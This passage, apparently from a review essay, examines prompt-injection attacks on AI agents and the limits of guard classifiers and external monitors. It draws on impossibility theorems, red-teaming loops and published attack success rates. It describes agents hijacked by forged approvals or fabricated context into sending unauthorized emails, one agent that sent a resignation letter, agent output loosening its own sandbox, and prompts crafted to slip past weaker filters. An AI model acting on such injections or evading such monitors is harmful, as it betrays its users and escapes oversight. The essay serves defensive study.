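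*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the most direct argument that δ can reach zero. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of the department has approved it. An assistant that handles refunds should act on the email if the approval is real, but the same email, word for word, is an attack if the sender made the approval up.

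Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base this on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether passing on information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and what authority permits it. They apply the same five questions to an agent's actions. An attacker can supply a false answer to any of them, and an agent that rejects every answer it can't check will also reject true ones.

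The formal version is short. Suppose an agent observes exactly the same thing, o, in two situations. In one, a certain action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has produced the same observation and the action is not appropriate. Let p be the probability that the agent acts after observing o. The agent can't tell the situations apart, so p is the same in both, and

P(acts in the attack) + P(refuses in the honest case) = p + (1 − p) = 1.

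At least one of the errors therefore has a probability of 50% or more. If the agent always responds to o the same way, one of the errors is certain. This is the TV bound with TV equal to 0. The observation o includes everything the agent has when it decides, such as its memory, the conversation so far and the results of any checks.

The proof is correct, but it applies to one pair of situations at a time. The effect on a guard's overall error rates depends on how common such pairs are. Suppose that 1% of benign emails contain a claim of approval that the guard can't check, that 10% of attacks look exactly like them, and that the guard makes no other mistakes. If it flags all such emails, it catches every attack at an FPR of 1%. If its FPR must stay at or below 0.1%, it can flag only a tenth of them, chosen at random, so it misses 9% of all attacks.

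Attackers who learn this will send only emails of that kind, and the guard will then miss 90% of attacks. TV is still 0.99, because 99% of benign emails look nothing like the attacks. So even a very high TV doesn't guarantee good recall at a strict FPR.

### The paired-email test

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested whether existing guards can recognize false claims of authority. They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the two emails in each pair identical except for one clause. In one email, the clause claimed that the recipient's email assistant already had permission to act. In the other, a neutral clause might mention that an automated reply would be fine. Both emails mentioned the assistant, so a guard couldn't use that word to tell them apart.

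Meta's Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 scored the 8,400 emails without access to the user's request. Their AUROCs were 0.43 and 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Prompt Guard scored the neutral email higher than the attack slightly more often than not. One possible reason is that the rules for generating the attacks prohibited direct requests to the assistant, while many of the neutral emails invited it to reply. A guard trained to detect instructions could reasonably give the neutral emails higher scores.

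These results show that two existing guards miss this kind of attack, but they don't prove that every guard would. The theorem doesn't apply to the texts of the emails, because the emails in a pair were not identical. A guard trained on similar examples could probably learn to recognize claims of prior permission. It would then flag true claims too, but the test includes no true claims, so it can't measure these false positives.

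The user's request would also have been enough to decide many of these cases. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant shouldn't have replied to either version of the email. Llama 3.3 70B nevertheless replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. A version trained with SecAlign to resist injections did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim of authority raised the reply rate by only about three to four points. Both models failed mainly because they ignored the limits of the user's request, which they could see.

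Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't prove that every system has a pair of indistinguishable situations. Additional verification can make a pair distinguishable, and the theorem then no longer applies to it. They argue informally that some pairs will always remain, because attackers can invent an endless variety of situations and each kind of check covers only some of them. This argument is plausible for a general assistant that acts on many people's emails, but much less convincing for a single dangerous action, such as a bank transfer, where one reliable check may cover every case that matters.

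### Instructions and data in one representation

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, look for the cause of the vulnerability inside the language model. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is the same whether the token comes from the developer's instructions or a web page.

They define a property called Semantic-Faithful Control, which concerns decisions such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory. A model has the property if untrusted texts with the same meaning always lead to the same decisions, however the texts express that meaning. Their argument that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee this has three steps:

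1. **The model can't always tell where text came from.** If trusted and untrusted text produce overlapping internal representations, even the best guess about a text's origin is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV), assuming that both origins are equally likely. TV here is the distance between the two sets of representations.
2. **Untrusted text affects decisions.** The model's attention mechanism mixes information from the whole prompt into the hidden states that determine its next action.
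3. **Training can't cover every wording.** People can express one meaning in endless ways, and a model trains on only some of them.

The three steps show only that training doesn't guarantee the model's decision on wording outside the training data. They don't show that the property must fail for some such wording, as Pant and colleagues conclude, because the model's decision may still be right. For example, a model that refused every request would be useless, but it would satisfy the property while processing instructions and data together, so a shared representation doesn't always lead to failure.

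Semantic-Faithful Control is also different from resistance to prompt injection. A model that followed every injected instruction, however it was worded, would have this property. A model would lack the property if it accepted a harmless request in one wording and refused it in another, even if it never followed an injected instruction. So even a complete proof about this property wouldn't settle whether injections are avoidable.

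### Does "no guarantee" mean a practical attack?

Pant and colleagues' own experiment illustrates the difference. They tried five known injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and neither model obeyed any of them. The replies changed in length and framing, which is evidence that the untrusted text had some influence, but they acknowledge that these changes don't violate the property as they define it.

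Their other measurements only partly support the premises. Between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in ordinary user messages, depending on how the model divides text into tokens. A single token is therefore often weak evidence of its origin, but models process tokens in context. The team also compared the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 texts of each kind. The two groups became more distinct up to the eighth layer and less distinct after that. The team measured this separation with a statistic other than TV, and two groups can score well below that statistic's maximum without overlapping.

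Many attacks on real models work, and training alone does not guarantee protection against them. The evidence for this is the attacks themselves. The theorem does not provide a success rate, a number of attempts or a method for finding wording that makes a model fail.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) similarly proves that some guards on a model's outputs must make mistakes, but not that they make them often. If the model can produce every finite string of characters, an error-free guard exists only if the policy it enforces is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text violates it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on all programs that would ever perform a harmful action is not, so every guard for the second policy is wrong about infinitely many strings.

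Those strings may be so long or strange that they never occur in practice. Amer and colleagues show that for any distribution of outputs and any error rate above zero, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. The guard in their proof allows only a finite list of permitted outputs and blocks everything else. There may be no known way to compile that list, so the proof doesn't help anyone build the guard, but it does show that undecidability alone doesn't force a noticeable error rate. The undecidability result also doesn't apply if outputs have a maximum length, because a perfect guard then exists in principle, although it may be impractical to find.

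They add that a low average error offers little protection from attackers who search for inputs the guard misclassifies. Suppose attackers make a share α of all requests, each of their requests gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ. The expected loss per request is then at least ασλ, whatever the average error. If attackers make one request in a thousand and succeed 10% of the time, and each success costs at least $50,000, the expected loss is at least $5 per request.

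### Does the result reach a separate guard?

The first step of Pant and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to an encoder guard that reads only outside text, because its input contains no trusted instructions to confuse with data. The guard has to separate malicious text from benign text, and both come from untrusted sources, so a text's origin doesn't determine its label. The third step still applies in a limited sense, since no finite training set can certify the guard's verdict on every wording.

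A generative guard is closer to the case they describe, because it reads its own instructions and hostile text together. Their argument gives a reason to doubt any guarantee about the guard's verdicts, though a verdict without a guarantee can still be correct.

Pant and colleagues exclude systems in which a program outside the model decides whether to permit a tool call. They also exclude models that process instructions and data separately or permanently label each token with its origin. Such a label would identify where the text came from, but the model would still need a mechanism to ensure that it treats the text accordingly.

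*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives another impossibility proof, this one for programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. It proves that no such program can at once make similar changes to similar prompts, leave every safe prompt untouched and make every output strictly safe. A proof checker verified the argument. The paper later excludes classifiers that reject inputs, though readers could easily miss this because the introduction mentions input classifiers as an example of this kind of defense. A guard with a threshold blocks one text and passes a nearly identical one if their scores fall on either side of the threshold, so it doesn't meet the first condition and the proof doesn't apply to it.

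### Filters much weaker than the model

The strongest theorem about separate guards comes from cryptography. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) considers a filter that reads each prompt and either rejects it or passes it to a more powerful language model. Whoever builds the filter can send the model test prompts but can't inspect the model's parameters.

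The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can create quickly but that take a chosen amount of computation to solve, with no shortcut even for many processors working in parallel. Cryptographers widely believe that such puzzles exist, but nobody has proved it. The theorem also requires that benign prompts be varied and that the filter accept most of them, since a filter could otherwise succeed by rejecting everything.

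Under these conditions, for any sufficiently varied source of benign prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that:

- the harmful prompts cause the model to produce harmful output; and
- no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell them from the benign prompts.

These filters lack the computing power to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, so their recall can be only slightly higher than their false positive rate. The total variation distance between the two distributions need not be small, and a filter with enough computing power could separate them. The result holds for any definition of "harmful" and "benign", so it can cover injections as well as jailbreaks.

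### A theorem about a specially built model

The theorem proves only that there is a model that weak filters can't protect, not that every model is like that. Ball and colleagues built theirs for the proof, and an earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), describes its behavior as contrived and deliberately pathological.

One such model is enough to show that no weak filter could satisfy a regulator who wanted to make every company's model safe without examining its internals. A company guarding one particular model, whose training it controls, only needs a filter that works for that model.

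Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) write in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, that the theorem doesn't imply that a given deployed model is already open to attack, because the vulnerable model is a new one built around the original. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes well beyond the theorem by presenting the result as holding for any system that relies on filters, now or in the future.

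Ball and colleagues defend its practical relevance by pointing out that security flaws that seemed artificial have led to real attacks before, including the theft of more than $60 million in 2016 through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain. As further evidence, they tested 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, of which 34% got past Llama Guard 2 and 79% got past ShieldGemma. When they altered the prompts to exploit the filters' limited computing power, the figures rose to as much as 88% and 92%.

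The first pair of figures is weak evidence for the theorem, because small guards miss many ordinary attacks for reasons unrelated to cryptography. The second pair is more relevant, but it measures only whether prompts passed the filter. The team gives just two examples to show that an aligned production model would then respond harmfully. The experiments make the gap in computing power a credible practical concern, but they don't establish that anyone could build undetectable prompts for an ordinary model.

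It is also unclear which filters are weak enough in practice for the theorem to apply. If the model takes t steps, the proof covers filters limited to fewer than about t^ε steps, for some constant ε between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5, for example, and the model took a trillion steps, the proof would cover only filters that took fewer than about a million. A guard with a hundredth of the model's parameters doesn't automatically meet that condition. But the limit applies to steps that must happen one after another, and by that measure an encoder that reads a text once may be far weaker than a model that reasons for thousands of tokens.

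### Stronger guards and the option to abstain

The main theorem doesn't rule out a guard as powerful as the model it protects. Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering takes computing resources comparable to the model's own and access to its internals. The access matters because they also prove results for models that cooperate with the attacker. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, for instance, even a filter with far more computing power can fail. Assuming such cooperation is appropriate for an untrusted model, but too pessimistic for most prompt injection, where the attacker misleads the developer's model rather than colluding with it.

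Marinov and Fitzgerald's notes give two reasons why a guard as capable as the model might seem pointless. A developer who had such a guard could use it in place of the model, and the guard might be just as hard to make safe. The first reason is weaker for prompt injection, because a model that follows an injection during a task can often detect the same injection when asked only to classify it. Running a second copy of the model as a guard could therefore help, though it would roughly double the computation. The second reason is still serious for a guard that reads hostile text and can follow instructions.

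The notes also describe an earlier positive result, from 2020, by Goldwasser and colleagues for classifiers that may abstain instead of guessing. Their method abstains on a new input if it finds two rules that fit all the training data but disagree about that input. Otherwise, it gives the answer on which all the rules that fit the data agree. When the correct rule belongs to a sufficiently simple family, the classifier rarely abstains on ordinary inputs, and it nearly always answers correctly or abstains on hostile ones.

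A guard would abstain by asking a person or a slower model to review the text. The method guarantees few abstentions only on inputs like the training data, so a new kind of document could cause many. It also assumes that the right label depends only on the input. That assumption fails for Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's pairs, where the same email is honest in one situation and malicious in the other, so a classifier that sees only the email can't label both correctly.

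### Verified senders and the user's task

Telling such pairs apart requires information from outside the message. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian mention cryptographic proof of a sender's identity, a check against external records, and a question to the user. If a company digitally signs its approvals, a forged approval without a valid signature no longer looks the same as a real one. The company can also decide that unsigned approvals don't count. The agent is then right to refuse an honest email without a signature, and the sender has to resubmit it with one. Verification doesn't help if an attacker takes over the approver's account, because the forged approval is then identical to a real one.

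Knowing the user's task can help even without a check on the sender. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran two experiments in which no attacker tried to deceive the agent. In the first, a user let an agent handle one kind of request from a colleague, and the colleague later asked for something outside that permission. Some agents first saw up to ten legitimate requests, which made the scope of the permission clearer. In the second, one email thread contained an approved internal task and an unapproved request to write to someone outside the company. Some users had said that external messages needed their consent.

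| Model | Out-of-scope requests carried out, no history | With history | Unapproved external emails sent, no stated rule | With stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.2 | not tested | not tested | 65% | 12% |

The stated rule worked better than the history, and the agents still completed nearly all approved tasks. The second experiment had only 100 scenarios, so 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. These figures are for the agents themselves, but a guard given the same history and rules would have the same advantage over one that sees only the email.

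Extra context can be unsafe because an attacker may be able to forge some of it. In a separate test with adaptive attacks, fabricated context made Claude Sonnet 4.6 send unauthorized emails in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The user's request helps the guard only if it arrives through a channel the attacker can't write to.

### Enforcement outside the model

A system can also avoid the classification problem by controlling actions. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions without error if it sees every action and can stop each one before it happens. No algorithm can determine from a program's text whether the program will ever delete a certain file, but a monitor can block the deletion when the program attempts it. The ban has to name the action precisely. A monitor can enforce "never send money to an account outside this list," but to enforce "never make an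 unauthorized payment," the system would again have to judge whether an approval is real.

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of such a guarantee for language-model agents. In these systems, a trusted program fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, and a monitor outside the model approves or denies each tool call. The proof compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if it reveals nothing to an attacker about the user's private data that the imaginary agent wouldn't also reveal.

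For example, an agent looks up a user's account number, reads an email and displays a summary. If the agent also has a tool for fetching web pages, an injection in the email could use that tool to leak the number. In Dongol's solution, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use. The model may still follow the injection and try to call the tool, but the monitor denies the call. The guarantee doesn't depend on recognizing the injection, so neither Pant and colleagues' theorem nor Ball and colleagues' theorem limits it.

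If the monitor withdraws the sending tool only after the agent has read an untrusted email and then a secret, an injected call can leak the secret first. Similarly, if a user approves the next message without specifying its exact contents, an injected call can use that approval to send private data. Approving the exact contents prevents this, but an attacker who can observe when messages are sent may still learn whether the private data match the approved reply.

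Dongol's main theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that when the model follows the injection doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses. The theorem covers leaks of private data, but not injections that cause damage without leaking anything. It also excludes agents whose model chooses every tool call as it goes, because they have no fixed plan to compare those calls with.

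The monitor doesn't interfere with the summary task, which never needed the web tool. But if it has withdrawn the sending tool, the agent can't complete a task that requires a reply after reading the email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem still holds in that case. The monitor blocks legitimate replies along with the ones an attacker wants. Dongol's definition of security doesn't count the blocked legitimate replies as a failure, because the imaginary agent has the same monitor and can't reply either. By that definition, a monitor that denied every call would be perfectly secure, so developers have to measure separately how many tasks their agent can still complete.

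## What do deployed systems ask of their guards?

Companies already run agents on email, code and the open web without proof that injections will fail. Large developers use guards as one of several layers, and they and government advisers assume some attacks will get through.

### Is a complete fix possible?

In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Programs can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

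David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused-deputy attack, someone with few privileges tricks a more privileged program into acting for them. Developers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but David C doubts that they can fix it in a language model, and therefore advises using ordinary code to limit what a fooled model can do. For example, an agent that reads email from strangers shouldn't have tools that its operator wouldn't give to those strangers. If the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model.

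According to the post, guards that block known bad phrases are unlikely to help much, because attackers can reword an attack endlessly. It also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" injection. Like Pant and colleagues' theorem, the post gives a reason why current models offer no guarantee, but it doesn't estimate how often a well-defended system would fail.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published two weeks later, is about the company's browser agent. OpenAI also thinks injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" and compares it to online scams, but it expects to keep lowering the risk by finding attacks before outsiders do.

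*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a June 2026 talk by Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). Fogel blames the same missing separation but doesn't call it permanent. On this view, defenders have to contain fooled agents until models and the software that runs them can enforce separate privileges.

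Fogel also warns that containment can fail. In some attacks, a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker, because the attack needed only commands on the list. In others, the agent's output changed the limits of its own sandbox. Meta's "Rule of two" is a simple containment guideline that an agent working without human approval should have at most two of three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Fogel finds the rule helpful but notes that researchers have demonstrated attacks on agents with only two of the three.

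Not everyone is this pessimistic. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites a test by Anthropic in which no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were typical, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. Anthropic later tested 110 other browser scenarios, and in seven of them Opus 5 followed an injection at least once with its safeguards off. With the strongest safeguards on, it followed none. The case for calling browser injection solved therefore depends on the safeguards as well as the model, and it is based on attacks that weren't tailored to either.

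### How OpenAI searches for attacks

OpenAI's method is a loop in which one language model attacks the browser agent and the company repairs whatever the attacks expose:

1. The attacking model proposes an injection meant to make the agent do something harmful, such as sending an email.
2. A simulator runs the agent on the proposal and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model uses the record to revise its proposal, and repeats this several times before submitting a final version.
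4. Reinforcement learning trains the attacking model on its successes and failures, so its later attacks improve.
5. OpenAI trains the agent to ignore the new attacks, giving priority to those that currently work. It also uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

In one attack found this way, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a malicious email in the inbox and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI reports that its attacker can make an agent carry out harmful sequences of tens or hundreds of steps, and that the attacker found strategies human testers had not.

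OpenAI's internal attacker has a clear advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's private reasoning. OpenAI also feeds attacks observed in real use into the loop. But an outsider needs only one kind of attack that the internal search has missed, and the researchers in Zorz's report found that automated attackers can keep rediscovering the same trick.

OpenAI's post gives no attack success rates from before or after an update, so it doesn't show how much the loop reduces risk. It also doesn't report whether the updates made the agent reject more harmless text. A guard updated by a similar loop would need new benign examples along with the new attacks, or it could flag harmless text, as the retrained WARD did.

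### Attack success with and without safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) gives much more detail. These are two versions of one model, and the injection tests used Fable, the public version. The safeguards tested include Anthropic's probes for tool outputs. A setting called auto mode adds a second classifier, which reviews the model's tool calls and blocks those that look dangerous.

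The table shows how often attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded. The safeguards were the probes alone in the first three tests and auto mode in the browser test.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
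| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an automated attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets. Professional testers had developed the browser attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7.

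In both coding tests, the probes cut the number of successful attempts by more than three quarters, but they protected far fewer scenarios from an attacker who could keep trying. The stronger attacker still broke 36 of 40 scenarios at least once in 200 attempts. The older attacker broke 18, and its successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. If each of its attempts had had the same independent 2.05% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken nearly all 40.

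Anthropic considers these tests deliberately generous to the attacker, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact task and setup in advance, and repeated failures increase the chance of detection. That reasoning is fair for attacks on a live product, but it's less reassuring if attackers can practice on a similar system of their own, as the transferred attacks in Zhang and colleagues' study suggest they can.

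The probes also helped some models much more than others. Against the stronger attacker, they cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 90.93% to 18.21% on Opus 5, but only from 19.47% to 15.76% on Sonnet 5. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but one possibility is that Sonnet 5 already resists the obvious injections, and the ones that still work on it are also hard for a probe to detect.

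Older results show how much an attack's success rate depends on the attacker. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. By September, the stronger version of Shade could break the newer Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios. Resistance to attacks during computer use seems to have improved. A single attempt on Opus 4.6 worked 17.8% of the time, and the success rate over 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. With the same number of attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of 14 scenarios, though the two tests may have differed in other ways.

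### Comparisons between developers

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark that allows a rough comparison between companies. It chose 1,804 attacks from public competitions that had worked on several models. The Claude models ran without their injection probes. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer. Against most of the others, the success rate was between 24% and 53%.

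These attacks are fixed, and the results change when the collection does. The Decoder reports an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 at 15 attempts. The September card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, reports 4.8%. Nothing suggests that Opus 5 had become weaker, so the additions were probably harder.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had low failure rates when attackers typed injections directly into the chat and higher ones when the injections arrived through tools and outside content. Guards for agents have to handle the second situation.

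All of these rates are for models that already have successors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out on November 9, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17.

More seriously, Anthropic's September results include no false-positive rate (FPR) for its injection probes or for auto mode. Stopping three quarters of otherwise successful attacks would be impressive at an FPR of 0.01% and much less so at 5%. Operators can see from the results that the safeguards help, but not how many harmless tasks they would interrupt.

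### When an alarm switches the model

Fable 5.1 also has classifiers that screen for dangerous requests about cybersecurity and biology. When one flags a request, the system can pass it to an older Claude model, which answers instead. This disrupts the user less than a refusal because the work continues.

In the coding tests, the switch made injections more likely to succeed. With the stronger attacker, Claude Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. The published figures imply that nearly nine in ten of the attempts that reached Opus 4.8 worked. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

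The classifiers determined which requests each model received, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two models. Gray Swan's fixed attacks succeeded about as often against the older models (0.06%) as against Fable 5.1 (0.07%). But the coding result shows that a false alarm can reduce security as well as convenience. If a harmless coding task resembles a cyberattack, the classifier may send it to a model that is easier to hijack. Anthropic is working on how its classifiers affect one another.

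### Low refusal rates on real traffic

The best evidence that a guard can have a very low FPR in a real product comes from a related problem, blocking jailbreaks that seek dangerous information, such as help with chemical weapons. For the guards described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and prohibited content, called a constitution, and had language models generate training examples from it. In an automated test, the guards cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. On real traffic, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

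The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. A low-compute first classifier, which includes a probe, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. The classifiers evaluate the model's answer together with the conversation that led to it, so they can flag a dangerous answer even when the request looks innocent.

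Since nearly all the traffic is presumably harmless, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%, or one harmless exchange in 2,000. At that rate, PromptShield's largest guard missed more than half of the attacks in its benchmark. But a guard can raise few enough false positives to use at scale and still give substantial protection, at least when the prohibited content is narrow and the developer can train on a lot of relevant data.

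Prompt injection is harder to guard against than questions about chemical weapons. People seldom ask a chatbot about them, so ordinary traffic contains few benign look-alikes, but emails, manuals and web pages are full of benign instructions that can resemble injections. A dangerous answer about weapons is dangerous whoever asked for it, whereas an instruction to forward a file may be what the user wanted. The closest equivalent to checking a chatbot's answer for dangerous content is checking an agent's tool calls against the user's request, which requires more information than a guard at the input has.

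The two rates also measure different things. A chat session might have a few exchanges, but an agent may check dozens of tool results in one task. With 50 independent checks per task, a false-positive rate of 0.05% would interrupt about 2.5% of harmless tasks.

Even classifiers for harmful requests have more trouble when the prohibited topic is close to legitimate work. In cybersecurity, for example, defenders and attackers examine the same code and use the same tools. Anthropic warns that Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers will continue to block some harmless or borderline requests because the company has chosen a wide safety margin. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later the same month, describes a similar margin as temporary while the company works to reduce false positives. An injection guard for software developers would face much the same overlap.

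### Choosing what an alarm does

An operator who can't lower the FPR can still make each false alarm cheaper. Suppose an agent makes n checks per task, the guard's FPR is F, and each false alarm costs the user c seconds. The average loss per harmless task is about nFc. If the operator is willing to lose B seconds per task, the guard is acceptable when

F ≤ B / (nc).

The table assumes 50 checks per task and an acceptable loss of 10 seconds. The costs of a false alarm are illustrative.

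| Response to an alarm | Cost of a false alarm | Highest acceptable FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Block the task, so the user has to do it another way | 10 minutes | 0.03% |
| Ask the user to approve the next step | 20 seconds | 1% |
| Send the text to a larger model for a second check | 1 second | 20% |

The second check in the last row has to be accurate, because its own false alarms still reach the user.

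**Asking the user** has a drawback that the formula doesn't include. At a 1% FPR, the user would see a false alarm in roughly every second task. When attacks are rare, nearly all alarms are false, and users who have approved many harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it. OpenAI ties some confirmation requests to actions instead of alarms. Its agent is designed to ask before certain consequential steps, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. This limits the number of requests, and the user can see what is about to happen when asked. OpenAI advises users to check both the action and the information it would share.

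**A warning** is even less disruptive, because work continues while the user decides whether to look. It suits products where a person reads the output before anything happens, like the contract reviews that Heimann and colleagues studied. It gives little protection when an agent can send money before anyone reads the warning.

**Logging** doesn't interrupt the user. David C recommends recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes and its tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal it before it works.

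An operator can also use logs to combine weak evidence from several messages. For example, if a guard flags half of all attacks and 1% of harmless messages, blocking on every alarm would interrupt about 18% of harmless senders at least once in 20 messages. If the operator acts only after three alarms from the same sender, that share falls to about 0.1%, while an attacker who sends 20 attempts is almost certain to be noticed. Real false alarms tend to cluster, so a sender who often forwards security reports could still trigger three alarms. The method also does nothing about an attack that works the first time or a sender who keeps changing accounts.

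**Restricting tools** lets the agent keep reading but takes away the actions that could do harm. Software outside the model has to enforce the restriction, as in Dongol's systems, but it could wait for the guard to raise an alarm before withdrawing tools. If only one in ten harmless tasks that set off an alarm needs a withdrawn tool, restricting would interrupt a tenth as many of them as blocking would. The operator could then accept about ten times the FPR for the same number of interruptions.

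An operator can use several of these responses with one guard by setting multiple thresholds. A moderately suspicious score might only create a log entry, a higher one might restrict tools, and only the highest would block the text. This doesn't help with attacks that the guard scores near zero, and the guards in Biswas's study gave such scores to many of the attacks they missed. Limits on actions such as bank transfers therefore need to apply even when the guard raises no alarm.

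Auto mode partly addresses the same problem, since its second classifier reviews tool calls whether or not the probes have flagged anything. If two such layers' errors were independent, their miss rates would multiply and their FPRs would roughly add. Two layers that each missed 20% of attacks and interrupted 0.5% of harmless steps would together miss 4% and interrupt about 1%. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both of its layers independently, but an injection that reads like an ordinary request may also lead to an ordinary-looking tool call. The browser test measured only the two layers together, so it can't show how often both would fail on the same attack.
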